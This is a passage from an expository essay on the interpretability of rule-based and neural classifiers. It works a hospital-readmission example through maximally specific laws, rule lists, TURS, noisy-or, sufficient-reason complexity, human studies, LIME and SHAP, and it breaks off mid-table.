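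Hempel turns this into a requirement of maximal specificity. Suppose someone explains why an object has property G by saying that it belongs to class F, where G has probability r. The explanation is acceptable only if G also has probability r in every narrower class within F to which the object is known to belong. The 90 per cent figure for malaria fails this test, because the probability drops to 5 per cent among infected people with the gene. Classes that settle the question by definition, such as "infected people who developed malaria", are exempt.

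Hempel intended the requirement for explanations of events that have already happened. When we decide how strongly to believe that something will happen, he says we should use all the available evidence. For such predictions, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For Vera, this is the class of 200 patients who had an earlier admission and live with others, and it gives the correct figure of 0.70.

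Reichenbach's rule is hard to follow when the table has many columns. With 50 yes-or-no predicates, there are about a quadrillion possible descriptions of a patient, and most patients would have a description that no other patient shares. There may also be good statistics for two overlapping classes but none for their overlap, in which case neither class is narrower than the other. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* proposes a method called random worlds, which treats all possible worlds that fit our knowledge as equally likely. The paper rejects searching for one decisive class as a general approach but keeps it as a useful heuristic for special cases.

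### Predictions that cannot contradict each other

Vityaev's group adapted Hempel's requirement to probabilistic laws. Nechesov and colleagues start from the laws that no other law refines. For each conclusion, they call the laws with the highest probability maximally specific. In the hospital table, the maximally specific laws are A, L → R (0.60) for readmission and ¬A, ¬L → ¬R (0.90) for no readmission.

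Nechesov and colleagues state a theorem that such laws meet the requirement, so adding any further true fact to the premise leaves the probability unchanged. The reason is that a rule's probability is a weighted average. For a rule F → G and a further fact H,

P(G | F) = w × P(G | F, H) + (1 − w) × P(G | F, ¬H)

where P(G | F) is the share of objects with F that also have G, and w is the share of objects with F that also have H. If H lowered the probability of G, then ¬H would have to raise it. F, ¬H → G would be more probable than F → G, so either it or one of its sub-rules would be a more probable law. F → G would not have had the highest probability after all. If H raised the probability, the same argument would apply to F, H → G.

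A → R fails the test of maximal specificity because adding the condition that the patient lives alone makes the law more probable. The probability is 0.40 among all patients with an earlier admission, but 0.60 among the third who live alone and 0.30 among those who live with others (⅓ × 0.60 + ⅔ × 0.30 = 0.40). The argument depends on negative predicates, because if the vocabulary contained H but not ¬H, the search could miss the more probable law.

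Two maximally specific laws can't contradict each other about the same patient. If A → R and ¬L → ¬R were both maximally specific, the first law would keep its probability of 0.40 when ¬L was added to its premise, and the second would keep its probability of 0.83 when A was added. Then 40 per cent of the patients like Vera would return and 83 per cent would not, which is impossible because the shares add up to 123 per cent. The same problem arises for any pair of opposite laws, because the probability of a law with a non-empty premise is higher than the overall share of its conclusion, and the overall shares of R and ¬R already add up to 1. Only one of the two premises has to be non-empty for this to hold.

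Vityaev and Odintsov (2019), in *How to predict consistently?*, prove that if the facts about an object are consistent, the predictions from maximally specific laws are consistent too. Their proof is general, as the premises and conclusions can be any formulas built from "and", "or" and "not". *Brain Principles Programming* gives a version for simple premises, where the facts must have a non-zero probability of occurring together. The facts and predictions together then also have a non-zero probability, so its method can add predictions to the known facts and use them to make more predictions. Speranski (2011), in *On Logical Consistency of Probabilistic Predictions*, gives a separate proof, similarly restricted to "statistically non-negligible" data.

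Nechesov and colleagues say that this solves Hempel's problem, and that neither Hempel nor his followers had proved that contradictions would not arise. The first claim is fair if "solves" means that the program never predicts both R and ¬R for the same patient. The predictions can still be wrong. For example, the law A, L → R is maximally specific but wrong about 40 of the 100 patients it covers. Whether a law is maximally specific also depends on the chosen predicates.

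Consistency also leaves many patients without a prediction. Neither of the two maximally specific laws applies to patients like Vera or to those who live alone without an earlier admission, and these two groups make up half of the 1,000 patients. The rule A, ¬L → ¬R gives the correct probability for Vera, 0.70, and no other fact in the table changes that figure. But the rule isn't a law, because its sub-rule ¬L → ¬R has a higher probability, 0.83. The overall rate could still serve as a fallback, but it would give Vera a probability of 0.80 rather than 0.70.

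The requirement works better in the variant with only 20 patients like Vera. In that variant, A → R has a probability of 0.60 whether or not the patient lives alone, so it is maximally specific, while ¬L → ¬R is not. The program would correctly predict that Vera will return. PLD as Demin and Ponomaryov describe it does not impose this requirement when it classifies. It avoids contradictions by choosing one rule, but that rule may describe the patient poorly.

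### Contradictions from small samples

Like Vityaev's proof about the complete set of laws, these theorems hold only for the true probabilities. *Brain Principles Programming* uses Fisher's exact test to select laws from a sample, and acknowledges that the resulting laws can contradict each other.

The test can easily accept a law as maximally specific when it is not. In a sample of 100 patients with the same proportions as the hospital table, 30 would have an earlier admission, and 12 of those would return, including 6 of the 10 who lived alone. Fisher's test of whether L improves A → R would give a p-value of about 0.12, compared with 0.0000006 for the full table. The program would reject A, L → R and treat A → R as the final law. A second mistake of this kind, about a law with the opposite conclusion, could produce a contradiction.

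*Brain Principles Programming* handles these contradictions with a score. For a given set of facts, the score adds up the weights of the laws that the set confirms and subtracts the weights of those it refutes. A law with probability η has the weight

γ = −log(1 + ε − η)

where ε is a tiny positive number that keeps the weight finite when η is 1. The program adds or removes one fact at a time, as long as each change raises the score.

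Suppose the program has wrongly accepted both A → R and ¬L → ¬R. With natural logarithms, their weights are about 0.51 and 1.79. Adding R to Vera's facts would change the score by 0.51 − 1.79 = −1.28, and adding ¬R would change it by +1.28, so the program predicts no readmission. The score works as a weighted vote in which nearly certain laws count for much more than the rest. For example, a law with probability 0.99 has twice the weight of one with probability 0.90. The guarantee from the theorems still does not hold, even though the score resolves the conflict.

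### What other methods do with the same laws

Other rule learners combine rules differently. The next table compares the results for Vera and for Oleg, who has had an earlier admission and lives alone. The last four methods use the same three laws about readmission: A, L → R; A → R; and L → R. This puts these methods at some disadvantage, because a real learner would choose rules suited to its own way of combining them.

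| Method | Oleg's risk of readmission | Vera's risk of readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| PLD | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Maximally specific laws only | 0.60 | no prediction |
| Rule list | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Union of the rules' patients | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Average weighted by coverage | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Noisy-or | 0.82 | 0.40 |

### Rule lists

A rule list puts the rules in a fixed order, and the first one that applies decides. Here the list could be: if A and L, then 0.60; otherwise, if A, then 0.30; otherwise, if L, then 0.13; otherwise 0.10. Each line's probability comes only from the patients whom no earlier line covers, so this list matches all four groups exactly.

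The order changes what a rule means. The second line describes only patients who have had an earlier admission and do not live alone. Its rate does not hold for everybody with an earlier admission, whose readmission rate is 0.40. Yang and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, object that to understand one rule, a reader has to go through all the rules before it. That is easy with four lines, but to understand line 30, Nikita would have to keep 29 exceptions in mind.

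Short lists are therefore much easier to read, and two well-known methods favour them explicitly. Bayesian rule lists start with a prior probability that is higher for short lists with short premises, and update it according to how well each list fits the data. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of errors + λ × number of rules

where λ is a penalty chosen by the user. It can prove that no other list built from the same candidate rules has a lower value. In the hospital table, predicting "not readmitted" for everybody gives an error rate of 0.20. Adding the rule "if A and L, then readmitted" reduces it to 0.18, so the rule is worth including if λ is below 0.02. No further rule would reduce the errors. The resulting list is very short, but it gives Vera the same answer as a patient with neither A nor L, whose risk is a third of hers.

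### Truly unordered rule sets

Yang and van Leeuwen argue that most rule sets that researchers call unordered have a hidden order. Their example is a flight that leaves a large hub in snow at 18:30 on 20 December. One rule gives winter flights in snow a 0.72 probability of delay, and another gives evening flights from large hubs a probability of 0.35. If the program settles the conflict by ranking the rules, the lower-ranked rule means "0.35, unless a higher-ranked rule applies". They do not discuss PLD, but the criticism fits it well because every PLD law has the unwritten condition "unless a more probable law applies", which a reader can't check without the other laws.

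In their own model, TURS, each rule keeps the probability computed from all the objects it covers. When several rules apply to an object, the model uses how often the outcome occurs among all the objects that satisfy at least one of those rules. Oleg satisfies all three laws. Of the 600 patients who have A or L, 160 returned, so his predicted risk is 0.27. The probability printed for A → R remains the share of all patients with an earlier admission who returned, whatever other rules the set contains.

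A figure of 0.27 is a bad estimate for Oleg, and the method relies on such errors to steer learning. Yang and van Leeuwen prove that overlapping rules make the model's expected loss higher than if it estimated each region separately, unless the true outcome rates are the same in all the regions. They measure the loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the true ones and grows as they move apart. For the rules A → R and L → R and the 600 patients they cover, the extra loss is

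⅓ × 0.022 + ½ × 0.041 + ⅙ × 0.244 ≈ 0.069

The terms stand for patients with only A, patients with only L, and patients with both. The last group is a sixth of the patients but accounts for well over half of the extra loss. The learner searches for rules that describe the data compactly, and errors like this make the description longer, so it tends to avoid rules that overlap and disagree.

Using only the patients who satisfy both rules would give Oleg the correct figure of 0.60. Yang and van Leeuwen reject this option because overlaps are often too small to give reliable estimates, and because a new object may fall into an overlap that never occurred in training. The estimate from the union can always be computed from stored counts.

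The union works badly for chains of laws like those in PLD, because A → R covers every patient that A, L → R covers. If a model contained just these two rules, the union would be everybody with A, and Oleg's risk would be 0.40. The refinement would not affect any prediction. A TURS model could separate Oleg from Vera with the rules A, L → R and A, ¬L → R, but the second is not a probabilistic law.

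When the rules are chosen for this model, using the union doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much. Yang and van Leeuwen compared TURS with eight other rule and tree methods on 31 datasets, using ROC-AUC, which for two classes is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. TURS was best or tied for best on 11 datasets and was never more than 0.07 behind the best method.

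### Voting and noisy-or

A program can also let all the applicable rules contribute. In a simple vote, each rule counts once for its conclusion, so Vera's two laws cancel out. The result also depends on how many similar predicates the table contains. If the table had separate columns for "admitted before", "admitted in the past year" and "admitted in the past two years", one fact about a patient could count three times.

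Averaging the probabilities uses more information. Yang and van Leeuwen report that the unordered version of CN2, a rule learner from 1991, takes a weighted average. If we weight Oleg's three laws by coverage, his risk is (60 + 120 + 100) ÷ (100 + 300 + 400) = 0.35. The two broad laws pull the estimate below the 0.60 of the law that describes him exactly. An average can't exceed the highest probability in it, so two pieces of evidence that each raise the risk can't reinforce each other. No single rule explains the prediction, although each rule still describes the patients it covers.

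Noisy-or lets the evidence accumulate. It treats each rule as an independent cause that may produce the outcome, so the outcome fails to occur only if every cause fails:

risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

For Oleg, this gives 1 − 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.82, far above the actual 0.60. The three laws are not independent causes, because the 60 readmissions behind A, L → R also count towards A → R and L → R. The formula therefore counts the same patients three times. Every extra rule with this conclusion also raises the predicted risk, even if the rule has a very low probability.

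To use noisy-or properly, we would have to estimate how much each cause adds. Patients with neither A nor L have a background risk of 0.10. A needs a strength of 0.22 and L a strength of 0.04 to match the groups with only one of the two predicates. Together with the background, these give Oleg a risk of 0.33, because the formula can't express that A matters more when the patient lives alone. Including the combination of A and L as a separate cause with a strength of 0.41 raises the risk to 0.60. The model then fits the table, but the number attached to A, L → R is 0.41, which Nikita could no longer check by counting the patients who satisfy the premise.

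## What a rule set explains, and to whom

Researchers often treat a rule as its own explanation. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021) consider unordered rule sets, or "decision sets", the easiest models to explain. They write that if a rule applies to an object, it is "the only explanation required". Demin and Ponomaryov seem to assume the same when they call models built from laws inherently interpretable.

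In PLD, though, the premise of the winning law can leave out part of the reason for a prediction. In the variant of the hospital with only 20 patients like Vera, the winning law for Oleg is A → R (0.60). Nikita would read that Oleg will probably return because of his earlier admission. But Vera has had an earlier admission too, and PLD predicts that she will stay out of hospital, because ¬L → ¬R (0.88) wins for her. The prediction for Oleg therefore also depends on his living alone, which isn't in the premise of his winning law. If he lived with others, the stronger law would apply to him too.

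PLD selects the same law for Vera in the original hospital table, where the law's premise explains more. PLD predicts "not readmitted" for every patient there who lives with others, so "lives with others" fully explains Vera's predicted class. It doesn't fully explain her reported probability, which is 0.83, compared with 0.90 for patients who live with others and have no earlier admission.

### Sufficient reasons

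A sufficient reason is a set of an object's features that fixes the model's output whatever the other features are. If f is the model and x the object, a set of features S is a sufficient reason when

f(x_S, z) = f(x) for every z

where x_S stands for the object's own values on the features in S, and z for any values of the remaining features. Much of the literature calls this an abductive explanation. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, give the example of a journal that rejects papers automatically. A paper with more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points is rejected, whatever it says.

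We can find a sufficient reason by starting with all of an object's features and trying to remove them one at a time. Suppose Oleg takes many medicines. In the variant hospital, the procedure goes like this:

1. Remove M. The prediction for a patient with A and L is the same with or without M, so M can go.
2. Remove L. Vera has an earlier admission too but gets the opposite prediction, so L has to stay.
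3. Remove A. A patient who lives alone and has had no earlier admission gets the opposite prediction, so A has to stay.

The result is {A, L}, which has one more feature than the premise of the winning law. It is minimal because no smaller part of it is sufficient. In other models, removing the features in a different order can produce a different minimal reason, which may be longer or shorter.

A contrastive explanation states what would have to be different for the output to change. For Oleg, changing either L or A alone is enough. This is a fact about the model, and it does not mean that Oleg would stay healthy if he moved in with his sister.

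Three yes-or-no features allow only eight possible patients, so Nikita could check all this by hand. With 50 predicates, three of them fixed, there are 2⁴⁷ ways to fill in the rest, or about 140 trillion. People can explain a large model in this sense only if there is a way to avoid checking every combination.

### Trees, linear models and networks

Barceló and colleagues compared three families of models by the computation needed to answer such questions. The decision diagrams, which include decision trees as a special case, are flowcharts of yes-or-no tests in which no path repeats a test. The linear models add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold.

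| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most k features change the output? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
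| With some features fixed, how many objects get a positive output? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means that the time a program needs to answer grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For the other entries, no known method is fast on every large input. A problem is in NP if a short piece of evidence can confirm each "yes" answer, and in coNP if it can confirm each "no". The complete problems are the hardest in their class. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably stay hard even for a computer that could solve NP problems instantly, and #P is a class of counting problems that most theorists believe are even harder.

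Sufficient reasons are easy to check in a linear model because only the worst case needs testing. Suppose a model gives 3 points for A, 2 for L and 1 for M, and predicts readmission at 5 points or more. To check whether {A, L} is a sufficient reason for Oleg, we set M to its least favourable value. He still has 5 points, so {A, L} is sufficient. {A, M} is not sufficient, because he could drop to 4 points if L changed.

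To check whether some fixed features are a sufficient reason for a decision tree's prediction, a program goes through the leaves with a different prediction. If an object with those features can reach one of these leaves, the features are not a sufficient reason. The work grows with the number of leaves instead of the number of possible patients.

Networks have no such shortcut in general, because they can compute any logical formula. Barceló and colleagues build these formulas from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, a unit that computes A + L − 1 outputs 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise, so it works as an "and". "Not" is just as easy to build. Explaining such a network can therefore be as hard as solving a logic puzzle of the same size. They also found, under a standard assumption, that the question about changing at most k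 features is easier for 6-layer networks of a restricted class than for 36-layer networks of the same class.

These results support the common opinion that networks are harder to explain than trees or linear models. They don't show whether trees or linear models are easier to explain, since each does better on one of the four questions.

### Why rule sets can be as hard as networks

In general, rule sets don't behave like trees, because a rule set can encode any logical formula.

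Suppose every rule in a set predicts R, and the model predicts ¬R for any object that no rule covers. Deciding whether a set of features is a sufficient reason for a prediction is then in coNP. If the features are not sufficient, some object shares them but gets the other prediction, and running the rules on that object is enough to confirm this.

To show that it is as hard as any problem in coNP, we can start from satisfiability, the best-known NP-complete problem. It concerns formulas made of clauses such as "X or not Y or Z", and asks whether some choice of true and false for the letters makes every clause true. We turn each clause into a rule that applies exactly when the clause is false. The clause above becomes

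¬X, Y, ¬Z → R

The model now predicts R for every object that violates at least one clause. For an object that violates the first clause, the empty set of features is a sufficient reason for the prediction exactly when the model predicts R for every object. This happens exactly when no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A fast way to check sufficient reasons would therefore also be a fast way to solve satisfiability.

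*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) compares seven families of models by how hard it is to answer nine questions about them. Answering these questions includes finding a minimal sufficient reason, counting the objects a model puts in a class, and checking whether a feature is irrelevant to a class or whether a loan applicant could lose an approved loan by earning more. A program can answer all nine efficiently for decision trees. Using reductions from satisfiability, the paper proves that all nine are intractable for rule sets of the kind just described, as they are for rule lists, random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network.

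Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, show that finding explanations for rule lists is computationally hard, and conclude that interpretability is hard to achieve for some lists. Looking only for short explanations may not help much. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, prove that probably no algorithm for finding a small contrastive explanation of a rule set or rule list stays fast as the model grows. They advise people choosing between interpretable models to consider this difficulty, since rule sets look simple but some of their explanations are harder to compute than those of decision trees.

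These are worst cases, and a list of a dozen laws will rarely be one. Satisfiability solvers, which researchers use for such questions, also handle many large problems quickly. The proofs cover rule sets without restrictions, so they don't show that sets of probabilistic laws, which must meet extra conditions, are equally hard. But they do rule out the argument that a model must be easy to explain because it consists of rules.

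### When the premise is enough

Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, worked out when a person can read an explanation directly from a rule. The premise of the rule that applies is a sufficient reason for the prediction if no rule with a different prediction can apply to the same object. The reason is also minimal if the whole rule set has no such conflicts and the premise contains no redundant condition.

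Checking two rules for a conflict is usually easy, because they can apply to the same object unless one requires something that the other forbids. In the original hospital table, three laws with non-empty premises predict readmission and three laws predict no readmission. Only two of the nine resulting pairs can conflict: A → R with ¬L → ¬R, and L → R with ¬A → ¬R. Background knowledge can rule out further conflicts. For example, any patient admitted in the past year must have been admitted before. Siala and colleagues give such facts to a satisfiability solver along with the rules.

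They then examined rule sets learned by two existing programs, leaving out those that took more than an hour to analyse. Orange, a general data-mining toolkit, produced sets with an average of 175 rules. About half of the pairs of rules with different predictions could apply to the same object. For Boomer, which adds up the contributions of many rules, the figure was 99 per cent. The authors expected this, because Boomer relies on overlapping rules for its accuracy. The figures count every conflict that the background knowledge allows, so some overlaps may contain no real object.

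PLD can tolerate some conflicts between laws because it ranks them by probability. The premise of the winning law is a sufficient reason for the predicted class as long as no conflicting law with an equal or higher probability can apply to the same object. Vera's law in the original table passes this test because the law it conflicts with has a probability of only 0.40, but Oleg's law in the variant fails. A program could run this test for every prediction and print any missing condition, for example "earlier admission, and lives alone, which excludes a stronger law". Demin and Ponomaryov do not describe such a program, but it would need only the laws PLD has already learned.

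A model that used only maximally specific laws with their true probabilities would have no such conflicts, so it would print a sufficient reason for each prediction.

### Explaining why no rule applied

Many rule sets contain rules for one class only and assign everything else to the other. A positive prediction then has a short explanation, but a negative one can be hard to explain. Suppose a model has ten rules for predicting readmission, each with two predicates that appear in no other rule. Two facts explain why the model predicts that a patient will be readmitted. Explaining why it doesn't predict this for another patient takes ten facts, one unmet predicate from each rule.

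Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025), in *Interpretable DNFs*, call a model interpretable only if every decision, positive or negative, has a sufficient reason with at most k features, for some small k. They prove that such a model needs at most 2kᵏ different explanations for all its decisions, however many features the data contain. The limit is 8 for k = 2, 54 for k = 3 and 512 for k = 4.

Decision trees of depth k meet this standard, but so do some models that only a much deeper tree could represent. For example, if a model predicts the majority value of five yes-or-no features, any three that agree are a sufficient reason for its prediction, while a decision tree for the same model must be five questions deep. Cooper and colleagues designed a family of rule sets that meets the standard by construction, and found it competitive with decision trees on various datasets.

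Predictions that follow an exclusive-or pattern have no short sufficient reasons, because the outcome depends on every input. If it is dangerous to take both or neither of two medicines, S and T, any explanation of the prediction has to mention both. If the outcome depended on whether a patient took an odd or even number of 20 medicines, every sufficient reason would have to include whether the patient took each of the 20, even though changing any one of these facts would reverse the prediction.

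PLD learns separate laws for each class, so a negative prediction usually has its own law. When only the law with the empty premise applies, PLD has the same difficulty as any model with a default.

### Redundant conditions

An explanation can also contain unnecessary information. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) studied the path from the top of a decision tree to a prediction, which most people would take to be the explanation.

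Suppose a ward calls a doctor if a patient has a fever, low blood pressure or sudden confusion. A decision tree must test these signs in some order. A patient whose only sign is confusion might follow the path "no fever, normal blood pressure, confusion", although confusion alone is a sufficient reason for the call. Changing the order only moves the problem to another sign. Izza and colleagues prove that with m signs, any accurate tree has a path of m conditions where one would be enough. A rule set can avoid this by using a separate rule with a single predicate for each sign.

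Learned decision trees often contain paths with redundant conditions. Izza and colleagues used a commercial program, Interpretable AI, to learn trees up to six levels deep. Of the 30 trees they list, 27 had at least one such path, and the share of these paths varied widely from tree to tree.

| Dataset | Paths in the tree | Paths with a redundant condition |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 22 | 86% |
| Mushroom | 20 | 80% |
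| Lending | 23 | 73% |
| German | 13 | 38% |
| Adult | 42 | 33% |
| Letter | 64 | 1% |

Redundant conditions were no less common in trees that other researchers had optimised to be small. In published examples of such trees, between 55 and 75 per cent of the paths contained at least one, and one path with five conditions needed only two. Izza and colleagues point out that in medicine, unnecessary conditions in a path may distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter.

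A program can shorten a path in a decision tree within a few milliseconds. Huang and Marques-Silva note in *From Decision Trees to Explained Decision Sets* that even this can be impractical where time or power is short, but they still conclude that decision trees need explaining.

Probabilistic laws can also include more conditions than the predicted class requires, because a predicate can raise a law's probability without affecting the class. In the original hospital table, the winning law for a patient with neither A nor L is ¬A, ¬L → ¬R. Either condition alone would be a sufficient reason for "not readmitted", so a reader who only wants to know the class needs just one of them, but the reported probability of 0.90 requires both.

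### Many small models

In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied why models that combine many smaller ones by majority or weighted vote, such as random forests, are hard to explain.

Explaining a vote among trees is intractable even if no tree exceeds a small fixed size, so the difficulty comes from the voting. Using fewer trees helps, because a program can check a sufficient reason by going through every combination of leaves, one from each tree. Three trees with 20 leaves each have 20³ = 8,000 combinations, which a computer can check easily, but 100 such trees have 20¹⁰⁰. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones if explanations matter.

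A program can easily explain a single linear model, but explaining a combination of even two is intractable. Combining several neural networks makes no such difference, because a program can quickly merge them into one larger network.

A single rule is about as small as a model can be, so a large collection of voting rules is an ensemble of very small models, the kind that Bassan and colleagues warn about. PLD doesn't use a vote to classify, because a single law decides. But the reduction from satisfiability shows that rules can be hard to explain even without voting.

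None of these results involves a human reader. Barceló and colleagues say that they do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and that most definitions refer to people. A computer can instantly find a sufficient reason with 15 conditions, but Nikita may still learn nothing from it.

### Experiments with people

The most direct evidence for rule sets comes from *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016), which presents a method for finding accurate sets of few, short rules that overlap as little as possible. In its user study, 47 students worked with either such a set or a Bayesian rule list. They first answered multiple-choice questions about how the model classified cases. Those with the rule set got 97 per cent right, compared with 82 per cent for those with the list, and were about a fifth faster. The students also described a class in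 their own words, and 81 per cent of the descriptions based on the rule set were accurate, compared with 17 per cent of those based on the list.

The large gap in the second task makes sense because exceptions pile up in a rule list. But the researchers were testing their own method, and the result applies to rule sets with little overlap. It may not carry over to PLD, where the laws in each chain overlap by design and a reader has to keep track of which law is stronger.

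Lage and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, varied rule sets to find out what makes them hard to use. They recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments. The rules concerned the meals or medicines of fictional aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to work out the recommendation from the rules, check a given one, or say whether a change in the input would alter it.

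Larger rule sets and longer rules slowed people down. New concepts that were defined in the rules and reused in other rules slowed them down more. Repeating the same terms in several rules had little consistent effect. Accuracy changed much less than speed, so people could generally cope with the more complex sets if they took the time. Questions about changed inputs were the hardest, which matters because a patient asks this kind of question when they want to know what would have made a difference.

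People who can follow a model do not necessarily use it well. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments with 3,800 participants, 1,250 of them in the first. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that had either two or eight features, with its weights either visible or hidden. The models' predictions were practically the same in every condition.

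People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who could see the weights were also less likely to notice and correct the model's large mistakes, for example on an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, possibly because the extra information distracted them. The experiments used only linear models, so the same may not happen with rules. But the result undermines the common argument that a person who can read a model will catch its errors.

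People's preferences are also a poor guide. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-Based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020) asked online workers which of two rules was more plausible. Across about 3,000 judgements, the workers showed no strong preference for short rules, and in some domains they had a weak preference for longer ones. The authors connect this with the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to consider a detailed description more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. In the classic example, people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, although the combination can't be more likely than either part alone.

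For PLD, this means that a false discovery could look convincing. If A, L, M → R got into the list by chance, a doctor might well find it more plausible than A, L → R, because it describes a frail patient more fully. Plausibility to experts therefore can't replace significance tests. Longer rules also aren't necessarily easier to use, since Lage and colleagues found that they take more time.

### What readability depends on

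The number of laws matters most to someone who has to understand the whole model. They could read ten laws in a few minutes, but not 500, however short each one is. Explaining a single prediction requires only the winning law and any stronger laws that could have overruled it.

A short premise is quicker to check, but it may be short only because an unstated condition excludes a stronger law, as with Oleg, and then the longer explanation is better. Overlap between laws with the same conclusion does little harm here, since it can change the reported probability but not the class. If overlapping laws have opposite conclusions, the reader has to compare them.

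The way a model combines its rules can also make it hard to interpret, even when its parts are readable. In *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) trained two networks made of "and" and "or" units to recognise whether a player had won at tic-tac-toe. Their own network recovered the exact rules of the game. The other spread the rules over many hidden units and ended in a layer of numerical weights, so a reader would find logical expressions throughout it but none that means "three in a row".

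Finally, the predicates have to mean something to the person who reads them. An invented predicate can shorten rules. For example, "frail" could be defined as an earlier admission, living alone and taking five or more medicines. The rule "frail → readmitted" looks simple, but the experiments with alien meals suggest that such definitions slow readers down. A doctor who already uses the concept loses no time, but Oleg would need someone to explain it to him, and he might want to know why the hospital keeps phoning him.

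## Explaining a neural network after training

Suppose the hospital uses a neural network instead of rules, and the network gives Oleg a 0.60 risk of readmission. Nikita can't find the reason in the weights, so a second program has to explain the prediction. It can score how much each fact about Oleg contributed, write rules that imitate the network, or describe what individual neurons do.

In the examples below, the network reproduces the hospital table perfectly. It outputs 0.60 for patients with A and L, 0.30 for A without L, 0.13 for L without A and 0.10 for neither. A real network would only come close, but exact numbers make the explanations easier to check.

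### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a program that explains one prediction of any model it can run. The idea is that a simple formula may imitate a complicated model well for objects similar to Oleg, even if no simple formula imitates it everywhere. LIME works in four steps:

1. It describes the object by yes-or-no components that a person can understand, such as the words in a document or the patches of a picture.
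2. It makes altered copies by removing components at random, and runs the model on each copy.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. It fits a linear formula with at most K components to the model's outputs.

The formula g is the one that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D² ÷ σ²)

where the sum runs over the altered copies z, f is the model, D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

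For Oleg, LIME would remove A, L or both. If all four versions of his record count equally, the best formula is

risk = 0.03 + 0.33 × A + 0.17 × L

so his earlier admission counts twice as much as living alone. The formula gives Oleg a risk of 0.53 instead of 0.60, because a sum can't express that the two facts matter more together. If σ is so small that only copies with one change matter, the weights become 0.47 and 0.30. The network and the patient are the same in both cases, and only a setting of LIME has changed.

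LIME can still reveal serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. The classifier relied on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the "Atheism" class, a pattern unlikely to hold for posts from elsewhere.

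Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits. The components may not be suitable for explaining a prediction. For example, no single patch is responsible when a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The model may also be too irregular near the object for any linear formula to fit, though LIME can measure and report the fit. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting the formula involves several sources of uncertainty, including random sampling, so a second run may give Nikita a different answer.

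### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing winnings among players who cooperate. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's prediction for one case and its average prediction.

SHAP starts from the average output, 0.20, and adds the facts about Oleg one at a time. After each fact, it computes the average output for patients who share all the facts added so far. Because this network matches the table, these averages are the probabilities of the rules ∅ → R (0.20), A → R (0.40), L → R (0.25) and A, L → R (0.60). A fact's contribution depends on when it is added, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders.

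| Order | A adds | L adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then L | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| L, then A | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.275 | 0.125 |

M adds nothing in any order. The two values add up to 0.40, which is the difference between 0.60 and 0.20. For n features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the size of the set, and v is the average output when only the features in the set are known.

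With 50 features, there are too many sets to try, so programs sample them. Programs also usually fill in the unknown features with values from other patients, as if the features were independent. This can create patients who could not exist, such as a male patient on the maternity ward.

### Where attributions mislead

SHAP divides a total among the features, and the share it assigns to a feature is generally not the effect of changing that feature. Suppose Oleg asks how much his risk score would fall if he lived with his sister. The network's output for a patient with A and without L is 0.30, so his score would fall from 0.60 to 0.30. Subtracting the SHAP value of L would instead give 0.60 − 0.125 = 0.475.

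Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this kind of mistake can be severe. Their result covers methods, including SHAP, whose scores add up to the total and which explain a sum of models by adding up the explanations of each. For sufficiently flexible models, such a method can do no better than random guessing at questions like whether a change in a feature would raise the output. They point out that running the model on changed inputs can work better, and answering Oleg's question this way takes one run.

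Different methods also give different answers about the same prediction.

| Explanation of Oleg's risk | Earlier admission | Lives alone |
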